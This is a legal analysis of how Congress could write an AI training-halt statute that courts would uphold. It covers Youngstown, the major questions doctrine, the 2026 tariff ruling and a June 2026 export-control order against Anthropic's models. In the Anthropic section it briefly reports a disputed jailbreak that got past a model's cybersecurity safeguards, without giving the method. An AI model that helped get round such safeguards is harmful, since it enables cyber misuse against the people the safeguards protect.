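# Drafting a federal statute to halt AI training that courts would uphold

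## The legal tests for an order to halt AI training

A training halt is a binding government order, or a statutory ban, that stops a developer from starting or continuing to train an AI model. As of December 2026, no U.S. federal statute expressly gives an official the power to order one, though several bills introduced in Congress would change that. Courts would judge a halt order by rules developed in disputes about other industries, above all the 1952 steel mill case, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

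Developers train a model by passing enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs improve. A training run is one stretch of that work. The largest runs use many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and developers measure their size in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers tend to train in stages, with a long first run on general data and shorter runs afterwards to shape the model's behavior, so a halt order has to specify which stages it covers.

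The order would name a developer and a model, or a class of models, and require the developer to stop the training run, or not to begin it, for some period. The developer would keep its chips, its data and the saved copies of the partly trained model, and could keep offering its older products. Some of the pending bills would also allow a different kind of order, to withdraw a model that customers already use.

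Officials can always ask a developer to stop training voluntarily, but they need legal authority to enforce an order with a fine, a prosecution or an injunction. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that the President's power to issue an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself."

### The steel seizure

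In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers could not agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, the board failed to settle it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea at the time. A few hours before the strike deadline, Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman wrote in the order that nearly all weapons needed steel and that a stoppage would "immediately jeopardize and imperil our national defense." He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

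The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge enjoined the seizure on April 30, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The government had not claimed that any statute authorized what he did. Two statutes allowed a president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it described the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. (Anyone drafting an emergency power might keep that phrase in mind. A procedure too slow for the emergency invites officials to go around it, and here they lost when they did.)

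The only remaining source of authority was the Constitution. Black held that command of the armed forces does not extend to taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He also held that the duty to execute the laws did not authorize the seizure, since a president who executes laws is not the one who makes them. Black regarded Truman's order as legislation, which belongs to Congress, because Truman had set a policy of his own and told his own officers how to carry it out.

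The history of labor law further weakened Truman's position. In 1947, when Congress was considering the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, it rejected an amendment to allow emergency seizures. It chose mediation, boards of inquiry and temporary injunctions instead. The Court upheld one such injunction in the steel strike of 1959. Justice Harold Burton considered it decisive that Congress had kept the decision about seizure for itself. Justice Tom Clark thought a president has extensive authority in a grave emergency where Congress has laid down no procedure, but he also voted against the seizure because Congress had laid one down.

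Truman's order was meant to keep the steel mills working, whereas a training halt would make the chips stop. Because a halt leaves the owner in possession, a government lawyer could call it the milder intrusion, and that argument has some force against the justices who worried most about seizure itself. It does little to answer Black's opinion, which depended on who had made the policy and hardly at all on how much property had changed hands. Findings, the written determinations of danger that officials attach to orders of this kind, do little to answer it either. Truman's findings were serious, and the three dissenters took them seriously, but findings could not supply a power that no statute had granted.

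### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* and also wrote a concurrence. Later courts have taken their framework from it more than from Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion. Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" with what Congress has done, and he described three situations in what he called a "somewhat over-simplified grouping."

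In category one, the President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is at its maximum because he has all his own constitutional powers plus all those Congress can delegate. In category two, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President has only his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share authority with him, and Jackson expected the result to depend more on events than on legal theory. In category three, the President does something that Congress has ruled out, either openly or by implication. His power is then "at its lowest ebb," and a court can uphold his action only by holding that Congress has no power over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had covered the seizure of property with three statutory policies and Truman had used none of them.

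The drafter of a halt statute wants an order under it to fall in category one. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions and the widest latitude of judicial interpretation," with a heavy burden of persuasion on whoever attacked it. A developer challenging the order would therefore have a harder case than the steel companies, which challenged a seizure that Congress had not authorized.

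Authorization from Congress does not make the order immune from constitutional challenge. The President gains only the powers that Congress "can delegate," and Congress cannot delegate powers it lacks. The Fifth Amendment bars Congress from authorizing an official to take liberty or property without due process, and Congress cannot waive the First Amendment. Jackson observed that when a court strikes down a presidential act that Congress authorized (category one), it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.

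If a president ordered a halt today without a statute, the government would argue that the order belongs in category two because Congress has enacted nothing on the subject. The developer would answer that Congress has legislated on related subjects, such as defense production, and that the President skipped the conditions it set. The bills of 2026 complicate this a little. A bill that expires without a vote is weak evidence of what Congress wants, but if a chamber voted down a halt power, the developer would have evidence close to the rejected amendment of 1947, and the order would move closer to category three.

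Jackson also gave a practical argument for legislating in advance. In 1939 the Attorney General had counted ninety-nine statutes granting the executive emergency or wartime powers that lay dormant until needed. Such statutes let the public know the limits of the power and let the people it affects know their rights and duties. Jackson suspected that the framers themselves had suspected "that emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies." He was unmoved by the argument that a president must have such powers without a statute, since Congress could grant them so easily.

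### Three rules for reading and testing the statute

In the steel case, the government conceded that no statute authorized its action. Modern administrations almost always cite a statute, often an old one, and the parties argue over what its words allow.

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear congressional authorization to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). A seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act let the agency set emission limits by reference to the "best system of emission reduction," and the agency relied on it to push electricity generation from coal toward gas and renewables. It projected that coal's share would fall from 38% to 27% by 2030. Six justices held that the agency lacked this power. They cited the novelty of the claim, the age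 and vagueness of the provision, the agency's lack of expertise in running a power grid, and Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program. They called the word "system," cut off from its context, "an empty vessel," and said that an agency in this position needs "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022). The Congressional Research Service (2022) explains that Congress seldom grants extraordinary power in modest or ambiguous language, so judges should hesitate to find it there. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, its 2026 tariff ruling, the Court refused to find a power to impose tariffs in an emergency statute.

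The second rule is that courts decide what a statute means. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was permissible. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use independent judgment about whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may treat the agency's view as informative but not binding. Courts still review an agency's findings of fact deferentially, and Congress may still give an agency discretion. When it does, courts determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. If a statute allowed a halt upon a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk," judges would therefore decide for themselves what those words mean, but would defer more to the official on whether a particular training run met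 that standard.

Courts infer the nondelegation doctrine from Article I of the Constitution, which vests "all legislative Powers" in Congress. Under the doctrine, Congress may not give those powers away, and it may leave decisions to officials only if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide them. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935, so the doctrine looks weak, but litigants would be tempted to invoke it against a statute that lets officials stop a whole line of industrial research.

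### Two separate questions

A judge who hears a challenge to a halt order has to decide whether Congress granted the power to issue it and whether the Constitution allows Congress to grant that power. The major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* apply to the first question, and the nondelegation doctrine and the First and Fifth Amendments apply to the second. Jackson's categories depend on the answer to the first. Even if an official confidently cites a statute, the order reaches category one only if a court, reading the statute for itself, finds that Congress authorized it.

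Suppose the Secretary of Commerce orders a developer to suspend a training run for ninety days, citing a law that lets the Secretary take "appropriate measures" to protect computer networks. The developer argues that stopping a run on this scale is a major question. If the judge agrees, the phrase "appropriate measures" is too general to support the order. The order then falls outside Justice Jackson's first category, which covers actions Congress has authorized, and the government has to defend it under the President's own powers, as it did in Youngstown in 1952.

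A judge might not agree that an order to halt training raises a major question. An order against one company's training run is smaller in scope than a plan to restructure the electricity supply of the United States, and it is unsettled how courts would weigh that difference. However, the companies involved are among the most valuable in the country, and AI has become a leading political issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A drafter does not need to predict how a court would rule on this point, because if the statute expressly allows the Secretary to order a developer to stop training, the government could still win the case even if the court finds the question major.

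A clearly worded statute can still fail on the second question. A statute that let the Secretary stop any training, by anyone, whenever the Secretary saw fit would plainly grant the power. But it would give the Secretary no principle to follow, and a developer could challenge it as a transfer of legislative power. Adding a trigger (the fact that brings a model or developer within the law), a required finding and a time limit would help on both questions, because these terms would define exactly what Congress granted and limit the official who uses it.

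In *Youngstown* the government lost entirely on the first question. Black thought the power of Congress to adopt policies like Truman's was "beyond question."

### The position in December 2026

Congress has not yet granted a power to halt AI training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), comes closest to expressly granting one. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development by statute until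 a new federal agency exists.

None of these is likely to become law in its present form. Bills that have not passed expire when the 119th Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trahan is already rewriting hers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. She published a section-by-section summary on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full text was still unreleased.

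The new Congress will be friendlier to a halt. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Sanders plans several AI bills for 2027 and still wants to ban the development of superintelligent systems. In September the outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying the country would lose its edge over China.

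President Trump remains the main obstacle. Before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, as Giella recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. On the figures above, the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Sanders told McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day" and so might still be persuaded.

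Trump objects to new limits on AI companies but says the government already has power over them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes his post of September 14: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He names no statute in the quoted passage. If his administration tried to stop a training run before Congress acted, its lawyers would have to find that power in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

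## The 2026 tariff ruling on emergency powers

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which never mentions tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The justices' opinions are the best guide to how they would treat a training halt based on equally general language.

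To use IEEPA, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Trump declared one emergency over drug trafficking and imposed duties of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. He declared another over trade deficits and imposed duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. His lawyers argued that courts could not review the declarations of emergency.

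Small businesses and twelve states sued. The government conceded that a president has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, a concession that Lawfare describes as the structural foundation of the case. The government therefore relied only on Youngstown category one, which covers presidential action authorized by Congress, so the tariffs were invalid once the Court rejected its reading of the statute.

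### Two words in a list of nine verbs

IEEPA lets the President investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit various dealings in foreign property, including importation. The government argued that a tariff is a way to "regulate" "importation", two words that are separated by sixteen others in the statute.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, answered that Congress had named many specific powers in IEEPA but not tariffs or duties, which it names in other laws when it wants a president to impose them. "Regulate" is a broad word, but the government could not find one statute in which it includes the power to tax. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities, but nobody thinks it may tax them. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, the part of IEEPA that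 covers exports would be unconstitutional. Presidents had used IEEPA regularly for almost fifty years, but never to impose a tariff.

Justice Elena Kagan also argued from context. The statute's nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing combine to make 99 permitted actions, and apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises revenue.

As a fallback, the government argued that a president who may prohibit imports altogether may also take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a prohibition because it raises money for the Treasury, so it does not fall anywhere on the scale between compelling and prohibiting. A drafter should expect a developer to make a similar argument. If a statute let an official ban the sale of a dangerous model, the government might argue that the statute also allowed the lesser step of pausing the training of the next one. The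 developer would answer that stopping research is a different kind of act from stopping a sale.

All of this reasoning concerns taxes, however, and a training halt is a prohibition. A government lawyer could fairly argue that the part of the ruling joined by six justices leaves open whether a power to "regulate" AI development includes a power to halt training. The dictionary definition Roberts quoted includes directing something "by rule or restriction," and he declined to settle everything that "regulate" covers in IEEPA.

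Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence cites an older case that bears more directly on a halt. In the 1850s the town of Cahaba, Alabama, set the price of a liquor license at $1,000 and jailed James Burnett for not paying the fine for selling without one. The town's charter let it grant liquor licenses and make whatever bylaws it thought necessary for good order. The Alabama court freed Burnett in 1857, reasoning that such a high fee amounted to a ban and that a power to license and keep order did not include a power to prohibit unless the charter expressly granted it. The case would give a developer strong support for arguing that a power to "regulate" does not include a power to prohibit, although a state decision of that age could persuade a federal court but not bind it.

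IEEPA does list "prohibit" and "prevent," but it would still be a poor basis for a training halt, because the threat has to come largely from abroad and the President may act only on property with a foreign interest in it. An American company training a model on its own chips does not obviously meet those conditions.

### How the justices divided

Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority on the meaning of IEEPA's text, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of his opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for very large powers. Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, declined to join that part because she thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reject the tariffs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

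In the three-justice part, Roberts relied on the size and novelty of the power. The government had predicted that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion, while the largest earlier case of this kind involved $430 billion. He added that the doctrine applies with particular force to Congress's core powers, such as taxation. That last point would help the government in a dispute over training, since a halt raises no revenue.

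The government asked for an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes, arguing that Congress writes them broadly so that presidents can meet unforeseen dangers. Roberts refused. The Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the 2023 student loan case. He cited Robert Jackson's warning about emergency powers in the steel case and pointed out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. The summary at the head of the ruling states, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes." But the Court's reporter of decisions writes that summary, which is not part of the opinion, and only three justices signed the passage it condenses. Kagan's group did not address the point, and Kavanaugh's group thought the emergency setting was a reason to read IEEPA generously.

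No majority held that emergency laws get no special treatment, but a drafter would be unwise to rely on such treatment. Gorsuch cited an 1841 English case in which a mine manager borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that even then he needed express authority.

Kavanaugh wanted a different exception, for foreign affairs, arguing that the Court had never applied the doctrine there and that Congress means to give presidents latitude in dealing with other countries. Roberts thought this made little sense for tariffs, since the government conceded that the President has no peacetime power of his own to impose them. Gorsuch was willing to relax the doctrine where a statute overlaps with a power the Constitution gives the President, such as command of the armed forces. Government lawyers would be tempted to present a training halt as a matter of national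 security, and either view might help an order tied to a foreign military threat. But an order telling a company in California to stop training a model because the model itself is dangerous looks domestic, and Kavanaugh defended the tariffs by observing that they did not apply to goods made in America.

### The wording each group would accept

Gorsuch is the strictest reader, and he was specific about what would have satisfied him. The words "tariff" or "duty" in IEEPA would have been enough, and so would "tax on imported goods" or any phrase of similar clarity. He denied that this amounts to a test of magic words. What he requires is specific language for a specific power, because broad language lets officials take powers that Congress never decided to give them. He thinks such a power is also hard to recover, since a president can veto the bill that would take it back. (Kavanaugh replied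 that Congress could refuse the money to carry the policy out.)

Barrett treats the major questions doctrine as part of reading a text in context, which includes the Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress. In an earlier case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. A babysitter who takes them to an amusement park for two days has followed the literal instruction but gone beyond what the parent meant. Gorsuch objected that the example works only because we already believe that people acting for others need clear permission for anything extraordinary, which is his own rule. Barrett answered that their views may be similar, but she would look for the most natural reading and accept less obvious clues, while he seems to want Congress "to speak precisely." She found no such clues in IEEPA.

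This difference might decide a close case over a halt statute. Suppose Congress let the Secretary of Commerce "restrict the development" of dangerous models, and required the Secretary to tell the developer when it may resume training. The power to stop training does not appear in the grant, but the notice requirement makes no sense without it. Barrett could well treat that requirement as a sufficient clue that Congress gave the Secretary this power, though Gorsuch might not.

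Kagan reads a statute's words in context, with some common sense about how Congress usually delegates. She dissented in the earlier major questions cases because she thought Congress had approved broad powers and the majority was narrowing them. A general clause in a law plainly about AI catastrophes might satisfy her, and probably Sotomayor. Ketanji Brown Jackson would also consult the committee reports. In the tariff case she relied on House and Senate reports from 1941 and 1977 that described a power to control or freeze foreign property and gave no hint of taxation. Gorsuch rejects this kind of legislative history, but a sentence in the committee report confirming that the bill covers training halts would have no downside for its sponsors and might help with Jackson.

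Kavanaugh accepted that the tariffs were a major question but found the authorization clear anyway. He asked four questions about general wording: whether the executive is finding a new power in an old law, how it has read the law before, whether the action matches the official's expertise, and whether the words are oblique or cryptic. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971. He defended it under the same phrase, "regulate importation," in an earlier statute, and an appeals court upheld it. Kavanaugh thought anyone in Congress in 1977 would have known this. Roberts answered that one ruling from a specialized court does not fix the meaning of a phrase.

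A new AI statute would do fairly well on Kavanaugh's test at first. It would be recent, no administration would have read it narrowly, and Congress could give the power to a department with technical staff. A statute with general wording would do worse as it aged. An official who used a 2027 law in 2045 against a method of building AI that Congress had never heard of would look much more like the agencies that lost.

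### Express powers and their limits

Roberts compared IEEPA with laws in which Congress has clearly delegated some of its tariff power. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets a president facing a serious balance-of-payments deficit impose a "temporary import surcharge" in the form of duties, of up to 15% and for up to 150 days. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 caps duties at 50%. Other provisions require a public hearing, an investigation or a published finding before the tariff takes effect. If IEEPA allowed tariffs of any size for any length of time, a president would have no reason to use any of these laws, and Kagan thought that reading would effectively nullify them.

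The government's best precedent was *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). President Ford had imposed license fees on imported oil under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which let him "adjust the imports" of a product that threatened national security. The words granting that power mention neither tariffs nor fees. The dispute was much like the one in 2026. The challengers accepted that Ford could use quotas but denied that he could charge money, and an appeals court agreed with them. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. It found nothing in the text that limited "adjust" to restrictions on quantity, and reasoned that quotas would not always be a workable answer to the threats Congress had in mind.

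Roberts distinguished *Algonquin* in two ways. Section 232 lets the President take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and IEEPA has no such language. The neighboring subsection of section 232 also mentions duties expressly, which Roberts thought made it natural to read the power as including them. In a footnote he added that the President may act under section 232 only after the Secretary of Commerce has investigated and found a threat to national security. Kavanaugh replied that the 1976 Court had relied on neither the "deems necessary" words nor the mention of duties. Judging by the two opinions' accounts of *Algonquin*, Kavanaugh seems to have the stronger argument, and Roberts's distinctions look like reasons supplied afterwards. But six justices joined them, and the Court said it would not extend *Algonquin* any further. A drafter who copied section 232 and let an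 official "adjust" AI development "as he deems necessary" would therefore be relying on a precedent that the Court has limited.

The role of limits is less clear, but I do not think an express power would fail just because it lacked a cap or an end date. Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress grants tariff power "clearly and with careful constraints," and that it had done neither in IEEPA. This could be read as making constraints a second requirement, in addition to clarity.

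Roberts used Congress's habit of limiting tariff powers to judge whether "regulate" was likely to include one. Gorsuch said that the word "tariff" or "duty" would have sufficed, and he did not also require caps or deadlines. Roberts treated section 232 as an acceptable grant although he identified no ceiling or time limit in it, only the investigation and the finding. Under the opinions as written, clear authorization does not require limits, though limits are evidence of what Congress meant.

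Limits would still help the government. Roberts repeatedly objected to a power without bounds in "amount, duration, and scope," and a judge is less likely to call a 90-day order against one developer extraordinary than an open-ended order against a whole industry. Gorsuch noted that under the nondelegation doctrine, the Court asks for more guidance from Congress when an action will affect the entire economy.

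Limits on specific powers also carry a risk for careless drafters. Suppose one section of a statute allows a 90-day training halt after a formal finding, and another lets the Secretary take "other measures" against AI risk. An administration that wanted a longer halt, or had no time for the finding, might turn to the second section. A court that followed Kagan's reasoning about the tariff laws would not allow this, because nobody would use the limited power if the unlimited one were available.

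### Phrases that failed, and a rule for drafting

The opinions in the Supreme Court's tariff case go back over four earlier disputes in which an agency relied on general words.

| Case | Words relied on | Power claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Nationwide ban on evictions during COVID-19 | Rejected, 6–3 |
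| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Vaccine mandate covering 84 million people | Rejected, 6–3 |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | National shift away from coal power | Rejected, 6–3 |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancellation of $430 billion in student debt | Rejected, 6–3 |

The eviction case is the closest to a training halt. A health agency told landlords to stop lawful evictions during a real emergency, relying on a power to make rules necessary to prevent harm. Gorsuch conceded that the Court had ruled against the agency without disputing that the ban was necessary to prevent the spread of COVID-19. A clause that let the Secretary issue rules "necessary to prevent catastrophic AI risk" would grant the same kind of power, and a developer could challenge a halt on the same grounds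 even if the danger was real.

The Court sometimes accepts general wording as sufficient authority. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), it upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of health workers under a general power to set safety conditions for health facilities. According to Kavanaugh, the Court stressed that states commonly required these workers to be vaccinated and that the federal government regularly required them to take other precautions. AI training has no comparable history, because no federal agency has ever regularly stopped it.

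The statute should therefore name the action it authorizes. "The Secretary may order a developer to suspend, or not to begin, the training of a covered model" would meet Gorsuch's standard, and wording that satisfies him should satisfy the other justices on this point. "Pause," "halt" or "cease" would work as well as "suspend." Words like "regulate," "oversee," "mitigate" and "other measures" may stay in the bill for lesser matters, but the power to halt training should not depend on them. If "other measures" ends a list of audits, tests and reports, a judge will probably read it as covering only similar measures, just as Roberts read "regulate" in light of the words around it.

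A court may read a precise statute to exclude whatever the drafter forgets to name. Roberts inferred from IEEPA's long list of powers that Congress had left out tariffs on purpose. A statute that names only "training" invites an argument over whether it covers later, shorter runs or the restart of a paused run. The definition of training has to settle those cases, because a judge who applies the doctrine is unlikely to fill the gap in the government's favor.

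### How much of the doctrine is left

Amar and Mazzone (2026) suggest in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power* that the justices' argument over the legitimacy, foundation and scope of the major questions doctrine may be the most lasting part of the ruling. Commentators disagree about what it implies.

Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review) that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. Kagan reached the same result without it, for much the same reasons, and Levin sees no sign that Roberts or Gorsuch would have voted differently if the doctrine had not existed. He considers Barrett's support "nominal at best" because she treats the doctrine as ordinary interpretation. Lawfare also warns that the doctrine may prove more fragile than the result suggests. The Volokh Conspiracy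 (2026), by contrast, notes that four separate opinions embrace it, though in different ways.

Levin argues persuasively that the major questions doctrine played little part in this case, but his argument is a weaker guide to the next one, because the dissenters did not reject the doctrine. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, called himself a strong proponent of it but wanted it kept out of foreign affairs. That exception would probably not apply to a dispute over a domestic training halt. The government could then face six justices who accept the doctrine in some form, while the three who decline to use it might be the most willing to uphold a broadly worded order. The justices divided the same way over coal plants and student loans, and the government lost both cases.

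## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, less than four months after the tariff ruling, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. For its authority, the Trump administration had to rely on another statute, an export law that had never been used for this purpose. The order restricted the use of finished models but did not stop the company from training new ones. Even so, News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) described it as the most significant federal intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point.

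### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released one of the models, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Fable was a version of the company's Mythos model with safeguards against use for cybersecurity tasks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards.

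The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic wrote that other companies' public models could also find these flaws and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

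The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would need a license "until further notice" to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person," including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models worldwide.

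Anthropic's technical staff then met with officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It left the restrictions on Fable in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time." The letter mentions that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but does not specify what the company had promised. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day.

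### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sends these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports, and it can do so without first writing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has fairly regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

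His first ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The statute requires the President to lead an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Secretary of Commerce then controls the export of those technologies, and may use "interim controls," such as informing a person that an export needs a license. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

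Lutnick also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Act. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it lets BIS require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

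Both grounds require an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick relied on this rule to cover foreign nationals living in America.

### The case that the authority was adequate

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework "facially plausible." Export law covers technology as well as goods, and it defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. If a foreign user could get Fable to explain how to build such software, the explanation might be controlled technology. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers.

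Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, states the government's case more broadly. Under that case, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. Mayer Brown, a law firm that doubts other parts of the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them.

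The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. If a foreign company with enough access can copy a model's abilities, selling access is arguably a slow way of exporting the model.

The government could make these arguments in court, but Rozenshtein's theory fits the letter poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick required a license for the models themselves and did not mention individual answers or any controlled items those answers might help someone build.

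### Where the order stretched the law

Customers use Fable by sending questions over the internet and receiving answers, while the model's parameters, also called weights, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. A bill that has passed one chamber is modest evidence of what a 2018 statute means, but together with BIS's opinions it would make it hard for the government to argue that the statute already gave it power over remote access.

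The distillation argument has a similar weakness. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model one either.

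The order was also far broader than the rule it cited. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every natural person who was not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, wherever they lived. A hospital in Toronto needed a license on the same terms as a Russian spy agency. The letter did not include one possible defense of this breadth, that controlled goods often reach hostile countries through friendly ones. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

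Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence end use he feared. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter did not mention cybersecurity, although the concern officials had raised with Anthropic was the jailbreak. A judge who wanted to connect the jailbreak to the legal ground would have had to supply the reasoning.

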